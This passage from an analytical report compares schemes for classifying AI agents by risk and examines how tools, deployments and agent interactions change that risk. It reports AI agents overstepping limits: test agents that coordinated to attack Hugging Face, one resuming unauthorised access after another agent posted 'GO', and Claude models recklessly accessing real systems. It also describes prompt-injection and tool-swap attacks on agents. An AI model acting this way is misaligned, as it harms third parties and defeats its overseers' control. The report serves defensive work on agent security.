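To get around this for autonomy, Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party certify an agent's level for other developers. Bank examiners have an easier job because they can ask to see a bank's internal records. In a framework for its examiners, the US bank regulator OCC (2026) suggests that classification may rest on the potential consequences, the agency transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. It notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions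 could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. NIST's definition requires a generative model, so it would exclude the rules-based agent.

### Twelve dimensions and three tiers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions instead of relying on a single property. The dimensions include what the agent may do, how many systems it reaches, how sensitive its data are, how long its memory lasts and whether its actions can be undone. The framework combines these scores with the five autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues to place the agent in a low, medium or high risk tier. Each tier has its own controls, such as audit logs for the low tier, kill switches for the medium tier, and third-party validation and reports to regulators for the high tier.

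A single score of 3 puts an agent in the high tier. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property, and there are good reasons for this rule. Averaging the scores would rank their example of a physical agent (1.92) as safer than an agent that merely calls outside software services (2.08). The physical agent's average is lower because a machine can injure people without holding secrets or talking to other systems.

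Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps to separate the medium tier from the low one, but under their published rules the average never changes the result. The scores put an agent in the low tier if they are all 1, and in the medium tier if the highest is 2, whatever the average. Apart from a possible adjustment for the autonomy level, the highest of the twelve scores determines the tier.

Twelve dimensions with three levels each allow 531,441 combinations of scores. One combination falls in the low tier, 4,095 in the medium tier, and the remaining 99.2% in the high tier. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but the seven examples Liu and colleagues work through also skew high, with four in the high tier, three in the medium and none in the low. Even a code-completion tool that does nothing until the programmer accepts a suggestion is rated medium risk.

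The physical agent and the agent that calls software services are both in the high tier, as is a decision-support tool that only gives advice but reads regulated data. All three might well deserve independent validation. But the tier indicates how carefully to govern a system, not which controls it needs. For example, a robot arm might need a light curtain, while a hospital's advice tool might need to encrypt patient records. Liu and colleagues have a separate checklist that affects which controls they recommend, with items such as personal data, financial transactions and real-time decisions. The checklist may be more useful to an engineer than the tier.

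### The three systems in each scheme

The placements below assume that the extension's user is an employee who approves its risky actions, that nobody reviews the microservice's refunds, and that the robot's operator gives it a job and then only watches.

| Scheme | Extension | Microservice | Robot | Separates all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, tool functions | Computer use | Software extensions | Physical extensions | Yes |
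| NIST, access grid | Untrusted, constrained write | Trusted or untrusted, constrained write | Untrusted, constrained write | No |
| NIST, planned overlays | Single agent | Single agent | Single agent | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 | No |
| AWS | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 | No |
| Srinivas | Browser, device, employee | Programmatic, remote, company | Programmatic, device, company | Yes |
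| Neelou and colleagues | Browser agent | Closest to a business process agent | No class | Only by omitting the robot |
| Liu and colleagues, agent type | Tool-using agent | Transaction agent | Physical agent | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, risk tier | High | High, on the wording of the rubric | High | No |

The schemes that separate all three systems classify agents by the kind of tool, credential or product. The schemes based on the amount of access, supervision or risk group at least two of the systems together, because a refund and a collision can be equally serious and equally unsupervised. A scheme from the second group might be enough for a regulator deciding how closely to watch an agent, but an engineer securing the agent would also need one from the first.

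Assigning the microservice a level also required some interpretation. Feng and colleagues define a user as a human or an AI that makes the initial request. The microservice gets its requests from an ordinary program, so strictly speaking it has no user, unless one counts the person who set up that program.

### Whether assessors would agree

No published study appears to have had several people classify the same agents under any of these schemes. Two studies that used similar scales for other purposes give some idea of how much agreement to expect. Both report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

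In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), raters sorted developers' survey answers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI into five levels, with excellent agreement (0.93). In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), experts agreed much less when judging how far AI could automate various work tasks (0.54) and how much human involvement each task needed (0.51), even though they had to show practical experience with AI or a relevant research background.

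The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the contrast makes sense because the first set of raters only had to interpret what someone had written, while the second had to judge what a technology could do. Classifying an agent from a complete description might resemble the first task, but classifying it from a product page, with half of its permissions unknown, would probably be more like the second.

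AWS's scheme has only four classes, or scopes, but AWS found that customers still had trouble with it. AWS says many organisations need the most clarity on the boundary between scopes 2 and 3, and it has published a table of attributes to tell the two apart. An agent that asks for approval before making payments but not before sending email is hard to classify, because its scope depends on whether sending an email counts as a consequential action.

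Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are subjective, and they score their own examples inconsistently. They describe transaction agents as able to carry out purchases and payments. Their rubric assigns full authority to execute transactions a 3 for what the agent may do, which would put the agent in the high tier. But their worked example gives it a 1, the score for read-only or advisory systems, which puts it in the medium tier. They also use a question-answering agent to illustrate two types, knowledge assistants and decision-support systems, and rate the first as medium risk and the second as high. If Liu and colleagues can't apply their own rubric consistently, compliance officers probably can't either.

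### Whether a class predicts successful attacks

None of these proposals includes measured attack success rates for its classes, and a sound test would be difficult to run. Researchers would have to attack many agents in each class with equal effort, then check whether knowing the class helped them better predict attack success rates for agents they had not yet attacked.

Anthropic's tests by setting, discussed in the comparison of the three systems, come closest to such a test for product type. Attacks succeeded most often in different settings for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, so the tests don't support the idea that one product type is always the most vulnerable. They also don't show whether classifying by autonomy level or identity would work better or worse.

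A class could still be useful without predicting how often attacks succeed. A company that knows its agent can issue refunds has reason to limit them, whether attackers succeed once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. But an insurer using the same class to set a premium would need evidence about how often such agents fail, and that evidence doesn't exist yet.

### The cost of adding dimensions

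Suppose a company sorts its agents on four axes with three levels each:

| Axis | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write into the input | Only the owner | People and systems inside the company | Anyone |
| Worst action | Reading | A change someone can undo | Permanent harm |
| Credential | The agent's own | Delegated by a user | A borrowed login |
| Supervision | A person approves each serious action | A person can step in | Nobody |

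This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 classes, and a fifth three-valued axis would bring the total to 243. If the company has 40 agents, at least 41 of the 81 classes will be empty, and most of the others will probably contain a single agent. Someone still has to decide which controls each occupied class needs, which is almost as much work as analysing the agents one by one.

Adding axes also reduces agreement between assessors. If two assessors agree 90% of the time on each axis, and their disagreements are independent, they will put an agent in the same class about 66% of the time with four axes and 28% of the time with twelve. Using only the highest score hides many of these disagreements, but it also means that a single mistaken score of 3 can put a harmless agent in the high tier.

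The company could merge many of the 81 classes because they would have the same controls. It could group company records with "anyone" if an outsider can get text into them, as a customer can with a payment reference, and with "only the owner" if not. It could group reading with permanent harm if the agent could leak private data, and with reversible changes if not. An agent's own credential and a delegated one can share a rule that requires naming the agent and passing on the user's identity whenever there is a user. A borrowed login has to stay separate because the company can't revoke it for the agent alone.

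On the last axis, being able to step in helps little if the agent finishes before anyone can react. Neelou and colleagues judged that 38% of the agents they scored complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly raise an alarm. For those agents, the second and third levels of supervision could be merged.

Each axis now has two levels, which leaves 16 classes. Approval matters much less when an agent can't do permanent harm, so the company could ignore supervision for those agents, leaving 12 classes. But the microservice and the robot are now in the same class, because both may read text from strangers, both can do permanent harm, neither borrows a login, and nobody approves their actions. To separate them, the company has to ask whether an agent can injure someone. Asking this about every agent that can do permanent harm raises the number of classes to 20.

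The existing schemes could be simplified in the same way. Levels 2 and 3 in Feng and colleagues' scheme could share security controls because neither requires approval for each action, though a user interface designer would want to keep them separate. A multi-agent system could use the single-agent overlay if no agent in it can get another to do something the first agent isn't allowed to do. In Liu and colleagues' rubric, the highest scores for decision scope and potential damage both refer to enterprise-wide effects, so the two dimensions often measure much the same thing. Srinivas's third question makes little difference for at least one product, a 1Password tool that fills in logins for browser agents. The tool works for employees, companies and customers, and only the source of the credentials and the approval process change.

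A company could also skip classes and let each answer about an agent add its own control. For example, an agent that borrows a login would get its own credential, and a safety engineer would have to examine any agent that can injure someone. Four axes with three levels each would require at most 12 rules instead of 81 sets of controls, and a disagreement between two assessors about one answer would affect only one control. AWS comes close to this when it recommends fixed controls outside the model for every agent and uses the scopes only to decide how strict those controls should be.

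Adding up controls in this way misses dangers that arise only in combination, such as the lethal trifecta. Some defences also work only in combination. According to Biometric Update, NIST's identity tenets rely on the combination of delegation, least privilege, keeping policy separate from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules to stop a confused deputy. The company would therefore need a few extra rules for particular combinations, but far fewer than 81.

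## What exactly is being classified, and when the class changes

Taxonomies classify "agents", but the word can refer to five different things. The model is the trained network. The product is what a vendor sells under one name, usually a model with a scaffold and some standard tools. A configuration is the product with a particular set of tools, permissions and settings. A deployment is a configuration installed somewhere, with real data, credentials and surrounding systems. A session is one run of that deployment.

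Vendors can most easily classify the model or the product, because they can do it once for all customers, but that class is the least informative about risk. Anthropic told NIST that most security evaluation focuses on the model, which is only one of four layers that determine what an agent can do, along with its tools, the harness and the environment it runs in.

These other layers can change how the model behaves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure during a cybersecurity exercise. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, but a class based on the model alone would not reflect this difference.

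### One coding agent in four deployments

Suppose a software company installs the same version of one coding agent in four places.

| Deployment | Whose text can reach the model | Worst thing a hijacked agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with a copy of the code and no network | The company's programmers, and the authors of any outside code in the copy | Plant a flaw that a programmer later accepts |
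| The same sandbox with internet access | Also anyone who publishes a page the agent opens | Send the source code to a stranger |
| No internet, but credentials for the live customer database | Programmers, authors of outside code, and customers whose words are in the database | Change or delete customer records |
| Internet access and live credentials | All of these people | Send the customer records to a stranger, then delete them |

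In the sandbox, the company can let the agent work without interruption and review the code at the end. If the agent has live credentials, the company needs to require approval or set fixed limits before the agent changes a record, because a mistaken command could do the damage without an attacker. A product label such as "coding agent" covers all four deployments, so the company can't use it to decide which of these controls to install.

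The risk can also change within a session. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, according to Anthropic, the agent studies the code, asks questions and presents a plan before it changes any files. The agent belongs in a lower class while it is planning. But the user can end that phase by approving the plan, so the company deploying the agent should classify the deployment by the most dangerous session it allows. Classes for single sessions are more useful to software than to people. For example, a scaffold could withdraw the database credential as soon as the agent opens a web page.

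The deployment is therefore the best unit for a company's register of agents. Vendors can help by publishing an agent's class under its default settings and the most dangerous class a customer can reach by changing them. But vendors can't fully classify a deployment, because they don't know what is in the customer's database.

### Tools that arrive or change later

Adding a tool to an agent can make its existing class wrong. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes an agent with two skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a task. One skill read an Outlook inbox and the other sent email to any address. The inbox contained a phishing email and a finance chief's message with contract amounts. When the user asked the agent to check the mail and handle whatever was needed, it sent the contract data to the attacker. The attack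 failed when the agent had the same request and phishing email but no sending skill.

A scanner that checks skills one by one will miss risks that arise only when skills are combined. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives the example of a rule that flags anything able to both read files and send data over the network. A skill that can do only one of these passes, but the same rule flags an agent that has one of each if the scanner checks all its installed skills together.

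*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) measured the effect with one skill that finds targets and another that can act on them. Attacks never succeeded with only the first skill installed, and succeeded 1.4% of the time on average with only the second. With both installed, the average was about 34% under neutral instructions and 36% under explicit ones. The rate exceeded 90% for DeepSeek-V4 but was much lower for some other models. GPT-5.5 was among the more vulnerable models and the older GPT-5.4 among the more resistant, so a vendor's model update can raise the risk even if the user changes nothing.

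*When Safe Skills Collide* reports the highest compliance, 17 of 18, in a control test with no skills installed, which suggests that the model's disposition mattered more than the particular pair of skills. A list of installed skills shows what an agent could do, but not reliably how often it will do it.

A tool can also change after the user has approved it, particularly if someone else hosts it. Under the Model Context Protocol, the user typically approves a server once, after seeing a description of its tools. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the server may supply different descriptions later and that the protocol does not require a new approval. The protocol includes a notice that the tools have changed, but it only prompts the client to refresh its list. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol,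 reports that current clients do not alert users to such changes.

*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, illustrates the danger with a wallpaper tool. The user approves it, and the provider later changes it to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload the matching files. The name and version number stay the same, so the user sees no new approval request.

One remedy is to store a cryptographic hash of each tool's definition and ask the user to approve the tool again if the hash no longer matches. The hash is a short code that changes whenever the definition does. This would catch a rewritten description but not new code behind an old description, which *MCP-38* lists as a separate variant. Anthropic notes that a locally installed tool stays at a version the user can inspect, which considerably narrows the opportunity for unnoticed changes. For remote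 tools, Anthropic relies mainly on a reviewed directory and advises people to try tools from elsewhere in a sandbox first.

### Agents that start to interact

Sometimes one agent begins to use another's output, although no agent has gained a new tool. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) argues that this can defeat any scheme that certifies agents one at a time, because the scheme would certify a system as secure even if its individually compliant agents could cause harm together.

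For example, a law firm might use two agents. A mail reader summarises incoming messages and saves the summaries in a shared folder. A file sender emails documents from the firm's archive when a staff member writes a request.

| | Reads strangers' mail | Can open the archive | Can send files outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Yes | No | No |
| File sender | No | Yes | Yes |
| The two together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

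An assessor who examines the mail reader alone finds that a stranger could at worst make it produce a misleading summary. The file sender looks acceptable too, because only staff can give it work. An administrator then lets the file sender take requests directly from the summaries folder, to avoid copying them over by hand. A stranger writes, "Please send the Harlow contract to my new address." The mail reader summarises the message accurately, and the file sender sends the contract.

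This attack works because the file sender treats the stranger's request as if it came from a colleague. It doesn't need a hidden instruction, and it would work even if the mail reader were perfectly resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic describes the same danger when one agent supervises another. The supervising agent is likely to trust a sub-agent's output more than raw outside content, which in effect gives the attacker's content more trust. The firm could block the theft by restricting the file sender to addresses already in the client's record.

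*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of the point. If a forbidden capability requires two other capabilities at once, and each of two agents has one of them, neither agent can reach the forbidden capability alone, but together they can. This counterexample, which the paper describes as intentionally minimal, shows that combining safe agents can produce an unsafe system, but not that it usually does. Cheng and Tsao's split made a mailbox assistant safer by taking the sending tool away from the agent that read strangers' mail, whereas the law firm's link gave strangers a way to reach such a tool.

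Mallah also warns that many agents can fail in the same way because they run on the same model. If a firm has 50 such agents and an email fools one of them, it may well fool the rest. Testing each agent separately would identify 50 small risks, but not the risk that all 50 agents could fail at once.

He wants assessments of the whole system as well as of each agent, but concedes that nobody has a validated method for predicting or detecting unplanned coordination between agents. A firm with 40 agents has 780 possible pairs, but it can at least list the links that actually exist and follow each path from a stranger's text to a harmful tool. This works only inside the firm. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes that a monitor able to read every agent's context would help, but that the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms.

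### Two test environments that were not isolated

A list of links includes only the links people know about. Two sets of incidents disclosed in July 2026 show how far a system's declared architecture can differ from its actual one, even at companies that specialise in AI.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they turned out to have both. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

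Many of these nominally separate, isolated agents in fact formed one large multi-agent system with internet access. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, paused, and then continued after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part. Testing each agent alone would not have shown how it responded to pressure from other agents.

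The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the communication, so the counts are approximate. But OpenAI itself confirms that both assumptions were wrong. It says an internal team saw signs of both problems in late May, about six weeks before the July tests. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what the communication between agents meant. Some people at the company therefore had evidence that the declared architecture was false, but nobody reclassified the tests in response.

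OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. The review covered 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them.

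That count also soon went out of date, because in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

A check before the tests began would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection, and Anthropic says careful validation would have helped find the problem sooner. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolation beforehand, but the agents still got around it. An operator therefore needs to check isolation before starting an agent and keep checking while it runs.

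Anthropic's mistake also affected the agents directly, because their instructions contained the false statement about the internet. In July, the company thought the models had attacked real systems mainly because they believed everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. In reruns of the most serious case, the model, Mythos 5, did not meaningfully change its behaviour when given stronger hints that the systems were real, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. METR has agreed to investigate independently, so this account may change again. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

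Both companies were running models without their usual safeguards and had told the models to break into something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how an office assistant would behave. They are better evidence about record-keeping, since an administrator can misread an office assistant's network setting just as easily.

### Keeping a class up to date

An operator can reduce these problems by classifying each deployment and writing down the assumptions its class depends on. Mallah proposes describing every system's autonomy, authority, potential impact and surroundings before deployment. He also proposes an "AI Bill of Materials", a list of the model, scaffolding, tools and outside agents in a system, with their versions and known vulnerabilities. The list would help an operator find every deployment that uses a faulty tool, but it wouldn't show that a network connection is open. The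 operator therefore needs to record each assumption about the surroundings separately, with a way to check it.

For the sandboxed coding agent, the record could look like this:

| Assumption | Check while the agent runs | Change that reopens the class |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot reach the internet | A separate program regularly tries to make a connection from the sandbox | Someone edits the network rules |
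| It reads only the company's copy of the code | The scaffold logs every source | Someone adds a search tool or another source |
| It holds no live credentials | A scanner looks for keys at the start of each session | Someone grants a permission |
| Its tools are the ones the company reviewed | The scaffold compares stored hashes | A definition or version changes |
| No other agent acts on its output | An administrator's script lists the programs that read its files | Another agent gets access |

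A model update should also reopen the class, even if all five assumptions still hold.

The companies have adopted similar checks since the incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to run a monitor that is given the limits of the exercise and ends any run that breaks them. Instructions should read "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the first still applies if the configuration is wrong.

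OpenAI is investing in automated attacks that continuously test its isolation. For its most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Thirty minutes is a long time for an agent that can make thousands of calls an hour. Mallah argues that monitors of higher-risk deployments should be able to shut an agent down themselves, and OpenAI says it is working towards this for severe cases.

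He also recommends that permissions expire unless someone renews them. This helps when a change isn't on the operator's list or goes unnoticed, because someone has to look again by the renewal date. Such reviews can find many problems. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including broken tasks and misconfiguration. It required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before use.

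### Whether small operators can afford it

A three-person company can't do what these laboratories did. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research. That work involved much more than keeping classes up to date, but even a short record takes time to maintain, and small firms often have nobody assigned to do it.

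Frequent reassessment can also become a formality. If every corrected typo in a tool's description means reassessing the agent's class, an administrator will soon approve changes without reading them. Anthropic found that even its specialist reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. But the operator can't ignore small wording changes, because the model reads the tool's description and an attacker can put an instruction there.

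The usual reply is that effort should depend on what the agent can reach. Anthropic says that an agent confined to a scratch directory needs less protection than one that can change production systems, and Mallah would assess a read-only research assistant very differently from a group of agents that can make payments. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. The firm with the sandboxed coding agent could reasonably keep a one-page record and automate most of the checks.

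This reply helps firms whose agents can do little, but not all small firms are in that position. A two-person shop may give its agent access to every customer's payment details. For such a shop, the objection is strongest against Mallah's demand that people with no commercial interest in a deployment identify its risks, because an outside assessment could easily cost more than the agent saves. The objection is much weaker against recording what the agent can access and reassessing when that changes, since the owner has to know this anyway to limit the damage from a mistake.

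Vendors and directories could take on much of the remaining work. A client program that compares tool definitions can be written once for all its users, and one person can review a changed tool for thousands of shops. The owner can also remove assumptions instead of checking them. If the payment provider limits refunds to 50 euros each and ten a day, the agent can't refund more than 500 euros a day, even if someone adds a tool or connects another agent without telling the owner.
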